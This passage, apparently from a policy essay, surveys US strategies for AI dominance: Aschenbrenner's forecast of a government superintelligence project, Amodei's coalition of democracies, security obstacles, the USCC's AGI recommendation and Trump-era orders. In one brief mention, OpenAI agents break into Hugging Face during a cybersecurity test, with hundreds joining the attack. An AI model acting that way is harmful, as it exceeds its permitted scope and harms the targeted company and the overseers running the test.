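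Lyons and colleagues draw largely on evidence from Ukraine, where both sides have used huge numbers of drones and constantly changed their tactics. They conclude that sensors now make it very difficult to mass forces in secret and that the battlefield mostly favors the defender. If they are right, AI may do more to help the United States stop an invasion of Taiwan than to help any country conquer another. But in an opening letter, Schmidt and the project's president, Ylli Bajraktari, warn that the same visibility increases the risk of preemption, since forces that cannot hide may have to strike first.

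The letter also revises the belief in first-mover advantages that Schmidt's commission expressed in 2021. Earlier in 2025, Schmidt had co-written a proposal to deter any country from seeking AI dominance. He and Bajraktari now held that many innovations no longer give long-lasting advantages and that whoever adapts fastest wins. This partly answers the question left by the first two offsets. Rivals will catch up with each new weapon, so the United States will keep its lead only as long as it can keep producing the next one.

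## The case for a government project to build superintelligence first

Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AI improving very quickly, whereas Sullivan wanted a policy that would also work if progress leveled off. Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company dismissed him in spring 2024. That June he published a 165-page essay arguing that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. He expected the American government to end up directing the work because he thought private companies could not do it securely.

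### From AGI to a decisive lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He based this on growth in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with the gains from better algorithms. By his estimate, each had been growing about threefold a year, so effective compute grew about tenfold a year. He compared GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size by the end of 2027 could produce something like an expert colleague.

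Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold over four years. That requires somewhat faster growth than the trends he cited, since tenfold growth a year gives only a 10,000-fold increase. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools and letting it work on long tasks. The weakest step in his argument is the one from effective compute to ability. He admitted that comparing models with schoolchildren was highly imperfect, and the next 100,000-fold increase may not improve ability as much as the last one did.

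His second premise is an intelligence explosion. Once models could do AI research, companies could run hundreds of millions of copies, which he thought might fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one. At threefold a year, ten years of progress is roughly another factor of 100,000. On this account, a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would take about a year, starting from human-level systems. The copies would still have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments, so research would not speed up in proportion to the number of copies.

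Aschenbrenner then argued that a lead during this period would be decisive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American technological advantage over Iraq in 1991, and thought such a lead would probably overcome even a nuclear deterrent. If the explosion was fast enough, a lead of a few months might be decisive.

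Aschenbrenner also thought China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometer chips, the generation Nvidia had used for its A100, a leading AI chip of 2020. He thought higher manufacturing costs would matter less than people assumed. By his figures, manufacturing accounts for less than 20 percent of the price of an Nvidia AI chip, and chips account for 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data center. Manufacturing is therefore at most about 12 percent of the total, so tripling its cost would make the data center only about a quarter more expensive. This suggests that China could afford the chips, but he called it a critical open question whether its factories could make enough of them. He expected electricity to be the main limit on the largest data centers, and China had added about as much generating capacity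 in ten years as the entire United States had in total.

He expected American algorithms to be good enough to make up for a Chinese computing cluster 10 or even 100 times as large. But someone could explain the essentials of a new algorithm in an hour-long call, and he thought the leading companies' security was so poor that China could easily infiltrate them. China could also steal a model's weights, the numbers set during its training, and so get the finished system without training it.

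The case for a government project depends on all five premises. If there is no intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months matters much less. If China is not competitive, the United States can take its time. And if private companies can protect their work, the government could leave them to win the race.

### The project he foresaw

*IV. The Project*, a later chapter of Aschenbrenner's essay, describes how he expected the government to take charge. He thought AI would follow the pattern of spring 2020, when American officials dismissed COVID-19 for weeks and then Congress spent more than 10 percent of a year's national income in response. Models would keep improving until some frightening demonstration, perhaps a system that hacked critical infrastructure or helped a novice make a biological weapon, convinced Washington that AI was a military technology. He expected this change of mood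 around 2026 or 2027.

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the leading laboratories would then "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He suggested that laboratories, cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He did not think the government had to own the companies or employ their researchers. At some point between late 2026 and 2028, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the government's partners would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster at record speed.

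He wanted the project to avoid the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which the government hid from most of Congress and even the vice president. He suggested that the Senate confirm the new project's senior officials. He also wanted to bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO allies through something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on nuclear weapons and promised not to use them without each other's consent. Companies would return to civilian products once the danger had passed, as Boeing had used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

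The comparison with Lockheed Martin makes the project sound more ordinary than it would be. Lockheed builds fighter jets to the Pentagon's specifications and cannot sell them to anyone without permission. AI companies sell mostly to businesses and the public, and their investors have paid for data centers because they expect more such sales. If the government put the companies' best researchers and most of their chips into a secret project, the companies would have to give up much of that business, at least for a while.

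### Four reasons for government control

Aschenbrenner thought security alone was enough to justify the project. He doubted that any private company could protect its model if Chinese intelligence made stealing it their highest priority. Protecting the work would mean vetting and monitoring the researchers, restricting their freedom to leave, and guarding the data centers against physical attack. Only the government has the means to do some of this.

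His next reason was the chain of command. If superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in the world, he did not want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to control it. He thought an executive might even be able to use it to overthrow the government. Elected governments, courts and military law at least have experience controlling people with weapons. AI companies' special arrangements for restraining themselves had, in his words, "collapsed the first time they were tested."

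The safety argument is more original. Aschenbrenner expected that researchers might need to pause for perhaps six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure they could control what they were building. A project 24 months ahead of China could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but one only two months ahead would end up four months behind. Even if the country had a two-year lead, an American company one month ahead of a domestic rival couldn't pause without falling behind. Merging the laboratories would remove that pressure and let the country use some of its lead to work on safety.

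Regulators could in principle require all the companies to pause together, but Aschenbrenner thought they would be too slow, since the situation might change every week and the evidence would be ambiguous. He was not confident that a government project would handle the situation well either, only that several startups racing each other would do worse.

The fourth reason was to stop superintelligence from spreading. He thought a treaty between equal rivals would be too unstable. He wanted the United States to get clearly ahead first, then offer a bargain modeled on nuclear nonproliferation. Other countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses. In return, the United States would share the peaceful benefits with them and promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them.

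### A forecast and a recommendation

Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take over the development of superintelligence, and wrote that this main claim was "not normative, but descriptive." Yet he also called the project the only sane option and gave four reasons to want it. He argued that if a government project is inevitable, it should start early, because officials will need a couple of years to improve security and learn what they are doing. This is good advice if the forecast is right, but starting early could also create a project that nobody would otherwise have built.

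In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach accuses Aschenbrenner of calling for the largest peacetime nationalization of industry in American history a few pages after professing his faith in the private sector. This overstates the case, since Aschenbrenner expected the companies to remain formally private. But Aschenbrenner's distinction between prediction and advocacy does not remove the tension Dubach points out.

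Aschenbrenner also has money at stake. After leaving OpenAI, he started an investment fund, which Fortune (2025) described as a $1.5 billion hedge fund. The same profile noted that his essay promised historic gains to people who acted early. An investor in AI profits if others come to share his expectations. That does not make his expectations wrong, and many of them included dates, so anyone can check them.

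### How the forecasts have done

Aschenbrenner's forecasts of AI spending were, if anything, too low. In another chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he estimated that the world would invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026 and more than $1 trillion a year by 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* already puts capital spending on AI close to $1 trillion.

Aschenbrenner was less accurate about revenue. He expected a big technology company such as Google or Microsoft to earn $100 billion a year from AI by about mid-2026. *How did Leopold do* (2026), a check of the essay that its author had the AI model Claude carry out in March 2026, called this his clearest miss and put the best figure at $60 billion. Revenue then grew very fast. Benjamin Todd, in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), counted a combined $100 billion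 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic by July. Aschenbrenner was nearly right about the size and timing, but the revenue came from two companies combined, and neither was one of the established giants he had in mind.

Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI would be able to do a researcher's job by 2027 still has a year left, and it looks much more plausible than it did in 2024. OpenAI reported in "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. This falls short of what he predicted, because a researcher's job also includes projects that last for months, but progress is moving in that direction.

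Aschenbrenner was half right about China. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American leaders in model quality, which fits his view of China as a serious competitor. But China has not outbuilt the United States. In "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap", Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centers had only about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest in the United States. China has the electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. The number of chips, which Aschenbrenner had left as an open question, has mattered more than the power supply.

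His political forecast has the least support so far. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and the evaluation group METR found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. This was close to one of the frightening demonstrations he had imagined. California sued in response, but the federal government did not take over the companies, and in early December 2026 the strongest American models still belong to separate private firms. His window for the project runs to the end of 2028, so he may yet be right. His success in forecasting spending is weak evidence that he will be, because spending followed a trend he could extend, while a merger of the country's leading AI companies depends on what a few hundred officials and executives decide.

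### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In October 2024, Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed a strategy with a similar goal but no government takeover. A coalition of democracies would seek "robust military superiority" by securing its supply of chips, building powerful AI quickly, and denying or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would offer other countries a share of the benefits for joining. As more joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off accepting the offer than competing.

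This is close to Aschenbrenner's bargain with the rest of the world, and both men wanted the West to have a clear lead before offering it. They differed over who should build the AI. Amodei described how governments should use alliances and export controls, but he did not propose merging Anthropic with its competitors or putting it under military direction. His plan therefore lacks Aschenbrenner's remedy for the race among American companies, in which Anthropic is one of the leaders.

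Amodei made the link between a lead and lasting power more explicit in a January 2025 essay on export controls, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model. He argued that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only countries with the most powerful AI. Because AI can help build better AI, he added, they might turn that temporary lead into a durable one. His argument is a more cautious version of Aschenbrenner's second premise.

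By January 2026, Amodei was giving more attention to what the winners might do with such power. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he still wanted to keep chips from China and arm democracies with AI, but he also listed democratic governments and AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power. He proposed that democracies use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and called for firm limits on mass surveillance and propaganda at home. A coalition that respected those limits would give up some power it could have had, so his aim differs from getting the largest possible advantage.

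### The obstacles to building it securely

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the AI security company Gladstone AI, spent a year investigating how the United States could carry out a project like Aschenbrenner's, interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers and AI researchers. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they favor a national effort and agree that superintelligence could give whoever controls it a decisive and possibly permanent advantage. But they found security so poor that they did not think the United States had any real lead to protect. China could take what American companies discovered, so faster progress in American laboratories might help China at least as much as the United States.

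In November 2024, a team of former special forces operators visited a data center that housed AI computers for one of the largest cloud companies. One operator thought he could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The security manager estimated that repairs would take at least six months, during which the $2 billion facility would be useless. Simple, cheap additions to the building could stop the least expensive versions of the attack.

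The supply chain is harder to fix. Chinese factories make many of the transformers and other electrical parts that American data centers need, and a manufacturer can hide spying or sabotage devices in them. Many servers rely on a small chip called a baseboard management controller, which monitors temperature and power and keeps working when the server is switched off. One Taiwanese company makes about 70 percent of these chips, so an attacker who compromised its products would have a way into much of the world's AI hardware.

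Harris and Harris wanted American or allied factories to make as many of these parts as possible, but they acknowledged that this would take years. They also reported that several teams had provisionally concluded that existing data centers could not be upgraded to resist a determined government, so the project would need new buildings. Many of the researchers they interviewed expected AI to automate most software engineering within a year. If progress is as fast as Aschenbrenner predicted, a secure project may not be ready until after the companies have built the most important systems in insecure buildings. If progress is slower, the government has time to build securely, but the case for an emergency program is weaker.

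Staffing is another problem. A large share of researchers at the leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and Harris and Harris regard insider threats as serious. A project that excluded these researchers would lose many of the people who know how to build the technology. NSCAI had wanted to attract foreign talent for that reason.

Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that the government could not hide the project from China, because it would use too much electricity. Harris and Harris expected China to speed up its own efforts and try to sabotage the American ones, and recommended that American agencies start delaying China's progress from the first day. They accepted that this risked escalation, but argued that private companies approaching superintelligence would provoke much the same response. Private companies may well provoke Chinese sabotage, but that is a less convincing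 defense of American sabotage, which would be an additional provocation.

Harris and Harris thought the Department of Energy was the most suitable owner because of its experience with supercomputers, large infrastructure projects and nuclear security. But most of the specialists they consulted, including some in government, doubted that any department could run the work day to day. Harris and Harris recommended a partnership in which companies would do the research while officials supervised it and handled security and control. They wanted major decisions to require independent approval from several people, under something like the nuclear chain of command. They also wanted the overseers to speak directly to researchers instead of relying on company executives.

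Money is also a reason to keep the companies involved. Aschenbrenner estimated that the Manhattan Project at its peak cost about 0.4 percent of national income a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion today. Harris and Harris noted that the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, almost a fifth of what Congress appropriates each year through its regular spending bills. A program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would thus be smaller than what private investors were already funding. Harris and Harris proposed letting those investors earn returns from the project's safer products, while the government paid for the security and oversight that the market neglects.

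Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Harris and Harris blacked out many passages and most of their sources are anonymous. The claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory rests largely on what those sources believe. The practical problems are easier to check. Nobody disputes, for example, that data centers are hard to conceal or that replacing Chinese suppliers takes years.

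Harris and Harris support a national project, but they would secure the laboratories before pushing toward superintelligence, an order that works against a race. They also want the government to be able to stop if the systems look impossible to control.

### Congress's China commission

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 to report each year on how economic relations with China affect national security. The USCC's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) is dated November 19, five months before Harris and Harris published their findings. Its first recommendation was for a program to race to AGI.

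In the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the commissioners called on lawmakers to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." These are different standards, since a system can match people at everything without surpassing the best of them at anything. The program would need to specify which one it aims to meet.

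The commissioners asked for two measures, one of which was to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", along with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time, and officials may not commit money that Congress has not yet provided. Under a multiyear contract, an agency can agree to buy several years' worth of a product. If Congress later refuses to fund the remaining years, the agency cancels the contract and pays the supplier an agreed fee. The Pentagon buys submarines and aircraft this way because a supplier that can count on future orders will invest in equipment and offer a lower price. A company deciding whether to build a power plant for an AGI project would want the same assurance.

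The other measure was for the secretary of defense to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem." Under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, the government can require companies to fill certain orders before others. Orders rated DO come before ordinary commercial orders, and orders rated DX come before both. The requirement also applies to suppliers further down the chain. If a factory could not fill all its orders for transformers on time, it would have to supply the AGI program, with its DX rating, before a shipyard with a DO rating, and the shipyard before a hospital with no rating.

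The Pentagon reserves DX ratings for a few top-priority programs, such as the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missiles. In 2007 it also gave one to the armored vehicles that American troops urgently needed in Iraq. The rating is useful because few programs have it. An "AI ecosystem" could include chips, cables, generators and cooling equipment from thousands of suppliers, and if all of it had first priority, the AGI program would often compete with nuclear forces for the same parts.

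### Was the United States behind?

The commissioners' own findings give little reason for a crash program in AI. When they described the two countries as "neck-and-neck", they were judging emerging technologies as a whole, including batteries, where China was well ahead. In AI, they found that the United States led in models, total computing power and cloud services, and that it and like-minded countries led in advanced chips. They cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Engineers and industry insiders interviewed by *The New York Times* thought Chinese generative AI was at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman put the gap at two years or more.

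A leader can still have good reason to speed up if a rival is gaining. But the commissioners also described China's state-directed innovation as inefficient, and quoted researchers who found that most Chinese government investment funds fall short of their goals. The commissioners did not explain why a U.S. government program would avoid the same problems.

Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI." The journalist Garrison Lovely found no evidence for this in the commission's nearly 800-page report, which mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with the recommendation. China's official 2017 plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but Lovely thought its targets for the size of the industry reflected normal industrial ambitions, not an attempt to build a machine that could do everything. Like Klare in his criticism of NSCAI, Lovely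 compared the commissioners' claims to the "missile gap" of the 1950s. He also found basic technical mistakes in the report, including references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

The mistakes are embarrassing, but someone can get a product's name wrong and still be right about China. The missing evidence is a more serious problem. The absence of public statements could not rule out that Chinese leaders were pursuing AGI in secret, but commissioners who wanted Congress to fund a race needed to show that someone else was racing, or explain why racing would be worthwhile if no one was.

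Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, tried to explain this in an interview with Axios. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone thought. He believed it was critical for the United States to move first. By this reasoning, the United States should race even without evidence of a Chinese AGI program, because such evidence might come too late.

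DeepSeek gave Kuiken's argument some support. In January 2025, two months after the USCC report, the company's R1 model matched o1, OpenAI's best public model at the time, on many tests. The gap was much smaller than the commissioners had described. R1 showed that Chinese engineers could catch up quickly, but not that the Chinese government had decided to race for AGI. And if every absence of evidence is a reason to expect a surprise, as Kuiken's rule holds, the United States would have to race at all times and in every important technology.

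Kuiken said the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on industry. DuPont and other companies did build and run the wartime plants, but the government owned the plants and the bombs and was the only customer. That arrangement differs greatly from contracts with companies that already sell their models around the world.

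### What became of the recommendation

Congress did not create the AGI program in 2025. The closest it came was in that December's annual defense bill, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The committee's job is to study how the armed forces should prepare for the technology, not to build it.

In its 2025 annual report, the USCC turned to another race and asked Congress to adopt a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030, under which the United States would lead in using quantum computers for tasks such as code-breaking and drug discovery. President Trump did use the Manhattan Project comparison in November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission at the Department of Energy. The mission was to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. It aimed to speed up science and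 left companies to build the most powerful general models.

### Partial control

The recommendation's fate makes a full government project look less inevitable than Aschenbrenner thought. Convergence Analysis, the research group where Mateusz works, had already argued in August 2024 that "soft nationalization" was more likely. It expected officials to gain influence over AI companies gradually, through security rules, contracts, export controls and access to models, and seldom need to take the companies over. Aschenbrenner's example of COVID-19 supports this view better than it supports a merger. In 2020 the government agreed in advance to buy vaccines and used priority ratings to get manufacturers the materials they needed, but Pfizer and Moderna remained separate private companies.

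There may be little difference between partial and full government control of AI companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines how far the Defense Production Act might go. Read literally, the act seems to let the president control the distribution of scarce materials, services and facilities. A president could use it to direct so much computing power to one project that nobody else could train a leading model. The other companies would keep their owners but could no longer compete. Experts disagree about how likely this is and whether it would be feasible without the approval of Congress or the courts. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

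Merging the laboratories would not automatically concentrate enough computing power either. Epoch AI estimates that the best-funded developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta, together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. A government that wanted most of it would have to take chips from many other users, who would have good reason to object.

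Another objection is that predicting a government project can help bring it about. If officials in Beijing read Aschenbrenner's essay and the USCC's recommendation and conclude that the United States is about to seek a decisive advantage, they have a reason to start their own project, which American advocates can then cite as proof that they were right. The forecast may also have influenced Washington. Harris and Harris credit Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, and the USCC made its recommendation five months after he published. However, Kuiken did not mention him when he told Axios how the idea arose.

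### Shareholders or citizens

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "decisive strategic advantage", suggests instead that private companies should develop AGI under rules set by their host government, with shares that people and governments anywhere in the world can buy. He compares this arrangement with a Manhattan Project and with international bodies modeled on the CERN physics laboratory. The proposal's main attraction is that it uses existing institutions, such as stock markets and corporate law, and gives people in other countries a stake in the leading company's success.

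Under Grieco's formula, a Chinese stake in an American AI company could give China less reason to sabotage it, because some of the profit would go to China and the gap between the two countries' gains would shrink. But shares would narrow only the financial gap, and advocates of a government project worry mainly about weapons. Foreign shareholders would also have little protection if Washington decided that the company's best model was a military secret. Chinese investors would remember that the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022.

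There is also a case for nationalizing AI that is unrelated to beating China. In October 2026 the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalization so that the public would control AI. Aschenbrenner also wanted to take the final decisions away from chief executives, but he wanted government control mainly so that the United States could win. The two purposes would lead to different institutions. A project designed to win has to keep its work secret and can't easily stop while a rival is close behind. Public control requires that citizens and their representatives know what the project is doing, and it means little unless they can decide to slow it down or not to build superintelligence at all.

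## Dominance through private companies, 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration wants the United States to dominate AI and private companies to build it. Officials help by repealing rules, speeding up permits, buying AI systems and promoting them abroad. Aschenbrenner expected the government to eventually direct the leading laboratories, but so far Trump has mostly asked them to regulate themselves. His officials use the word "dominance" for almost everything, so the tasks they give agencies are a better guide to their aims than their slogans.

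### Orders and plans in 2025

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Three days later Trump signed "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

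The order mostly called for planning and review. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and asked them to identify agency actions under Biden's order that might obstruct dominance, so that the agencies could suspend or rescind them. He gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI. Trump did not define dominance. The order's title and opening paragraph are about leadership, the most modest of the four aims, and nothing in the order required more than leadership.

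The White House published the resulting *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, with more than 90 recommendations on innovation, infrastructure and foreign policy. In its opening letter, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. This language of primacy goes further than most of the recommendations, which concern matters such as permits, worker training and scientific data. A few aim at military superiority, including one for the Pentagon to arrange priority access to cloud companies' computing power in a national emergency. That would give the armed forces some of the benefits of a government project without government ownership.

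An action plan has no legal force, so Trump signed three orders the same day. One sped up federal permits for large data centers, another barred agencies from buying models with ideological biases, and the third set up a program to export American AI.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on November 24, is the closest he has come to a government AI project. Under the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the Energy Department runs the mission's central research platform. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*, the department had 120 days to catalog datasets that researchers could use with AI, and officials expected the work to improve national security through better materials, semiconductors and energy technologies. In December the department signed agreements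 with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. The companies would contribute much of the AI, for use with data and computers from the government.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright, quoted by CIO Dive, said the mission would ensure that America is "the global leader in artificial intelligence". Leadership describes the goal accurately, because the order did not ask anyone to build AGI, which Congress's China commission had recommended a year earlier, and a new battery material would be useful to Americans regardless of what China discovered.

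Trump's last AI order of 2025, on December 11, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by predicting that American leadership in AI will promote "dominance across many domains". Trump could not cancel state laws himself, since that takes Congress or the courts. The connection to China is also weak. Complying with 50 sets of rules costs American companies money, but a Chinese company that sells in California has to follow California's rules too.

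### How the largest ecosystem could bring power

The theory behind this approach, as stated on the government's website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "set the global standards" and gain wide economic and security benefits. An ecosystem here means everything from chips and data centers to models, applications and the people who build on them.

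Nvidia's software is probably the best example of how size could turn into power. Programmers have written for CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on its chips, since 2007. A laboratory that moves to another company's chips has to rewrite and retest much of its code. As more people use CUDA, programmers have more reason to write for it, and their programs attract more users. If the rest of American AI technology worked this way, countries that adopted it would find it hard to leave. American companies would earn the money to develop the next generation, and Washington could threaten to cut off an enemy.

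The July 2025 export order follows from this theory. AGORA's *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarizes its two main parts: the Commerce Department evaluates proposals for an American AI Exports Program, and other agencies support the exports with federal financing. Groups of companies would offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, cloud services, models and applications. Biden's officials had been more cautious. In their last week, they issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

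Exporting AI widely makes sense even for a government that cares a lot about relative gains. Kenya or Brazil may gain more from a deal for American AI than the United States does, but neither country is a rival. Washington fears that China will make the sale if the United States doesn't.

The theory is more convincing for chips than for models. A business that reaches a model over the internet can often switch to a competitor's by changing a few lines of code, so being first in a market may not keep customers for long. Governments can also set standards without a large AI industry. The European Union has a much smaller AI industry than the United States, yet American companies follow its data protection law because they want European customers. Buyers may hesitate to rely on a foreign supplier that can cut them off.

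Even if the theory is right, it supports only some of the four aims. Selling the software that runs offices and hospitals around the world would make the United States richer and more influential, which counts as leadership and might help with primacy, but it would not give the country a way to destroy China's missiles.

### Selling chips to China

The theory that American power comes from having everyone on American technology is hard to apply to China. It would make China's programmers some of the most valuable customers in the world. But if American power depends on China's shortage of computing power, as Sullivan and Amodei believed, every advanced chip sold there reduces the American lead. The Action Plan called for exporting American technology to every country willing to join an American AI alliance and denying advanced chips to adversaries. It also suggested building chips that could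 report their location, to catch smugglers.

The administration's policy on sales then changed several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with Biden's limits. In July it said it would grant the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack." In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has more than six times the raw computing power of the H20. The government would take 25 percent.

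In January 2026, a Commerce Department rule directed officials to consider applications to export certain chips to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. For each chip, the total computing power a company sent to China could not exceed half of what it had sold to American customers. The change did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

If Nvidia sells two million H200s in the United States, it can sell one million to China. American customers would still have twice as many, but the gap would shrink from two million chips to one million. Sullivan, who wanted "as large of a lead as possible", would count that as a loss. The policy looks more like the "sliding scale" that he abandoned in 2022, under which China could buy better chips as long as the United States had even better ones.

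Defenders of the sales say the exports take money and users away from Huawei and help pay for Nvidia's next chips. The second point is sound, and Reinsch made a version of it against Sullivan. The first depends on whether Huawei is short of customers. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that China's main problem is making enough chips, in which case Huawei will sell whatever it can produce and Nvidia's chips will add to China's supply. The sales can make China dependent on American chips, as defenders hope, only if the Chinese government allows it. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20. They can let companies import American chips while supplies are short and block the imports once Huawei has caught up.

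The government's share of the revenue adds a conflict of interest. Officials are meant to judge each sale by its effect on national security, but the government now earns money from each sale they approve.

### The Pentagon's strategy

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, published its own AI strategy in January 2026. In it, Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and speed up what he called military AI dominance. Military superiority is a clearer goal in this strategy than in the administration's other documents.

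Hegseth also ordered seven "pace-setting projects", including one to test new ways to fight using AI, one to build AI agents that help commanders plan and run battles, and one to give the department's three million staff access to commercial models. He wanted the armed forces to be able to use new models within 30 days of their public release. He gave officials 180 days to put terms into AI contracts allowing "any lawful use", the demand behind the department's dispute with Anthropic.

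Hegseth accepted in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that AI does not quite do what its users intend. By contrast, NSCAI and Sullivan had argued that reliable systems would help the armed forces move faster, because commanders won't use weapons they don't trust. Hegseth's view may be right for software that sorts supply requests, but it is harder to defend for a system that helps choose targets, especially if an enemy can work out how to make it fail.

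### Cyber defense and early access to models

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts more emphasis on AI's risks. It attributes American leadership to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but also acknowledges that advanced AI creates new security problems. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still presents the goal as ensuring that the United States "continues to dominate globally".

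Most of what Trump ordered was defensive. Agencies had 30 days to prioritize protecting military and civilian government computers. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would look for software flaws, check that they were real and coordinate repairs. Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including the most advanced AI models where appropriate.

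The order also set up a way for the government to examine powerful models before their wide release. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. If a model scores high enough, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) can label it a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. A developer that gave access only one day before would still be within the framework. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorized compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

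heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* doubts that the arrangement is really voluntary and describes the companies as "voluntold". The doubt is reasonable. AI companies want government contracts and permits for data centers, and Nvidia needs export licenses, so refusing a request from the White House could be expensive even if it is legal. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, refers readers to an analysis of the order by Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein called "AI Governance by Phone Call". Informal pressure of this kind is quicker than passing a law, but outsiders can't easily see what officials asked for or whether they treated every company alike.

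A test that shows which models are best at finding flaws would be useful both for repairing software, which doesn't threaten China, and for breaking into foreign networks, which the NSA also does. Chinese officials can't know which purpose comes first.

Three days later, the White House issued a directive on AI in the national security agencies, and in August it released a technology strategy. Tucker (2026), in *What Trump's tech strategy means for the military*, credited the strategy with important provisions to encourage innovation but had reservations about it.

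### "Super Intelligence" and the industry accord

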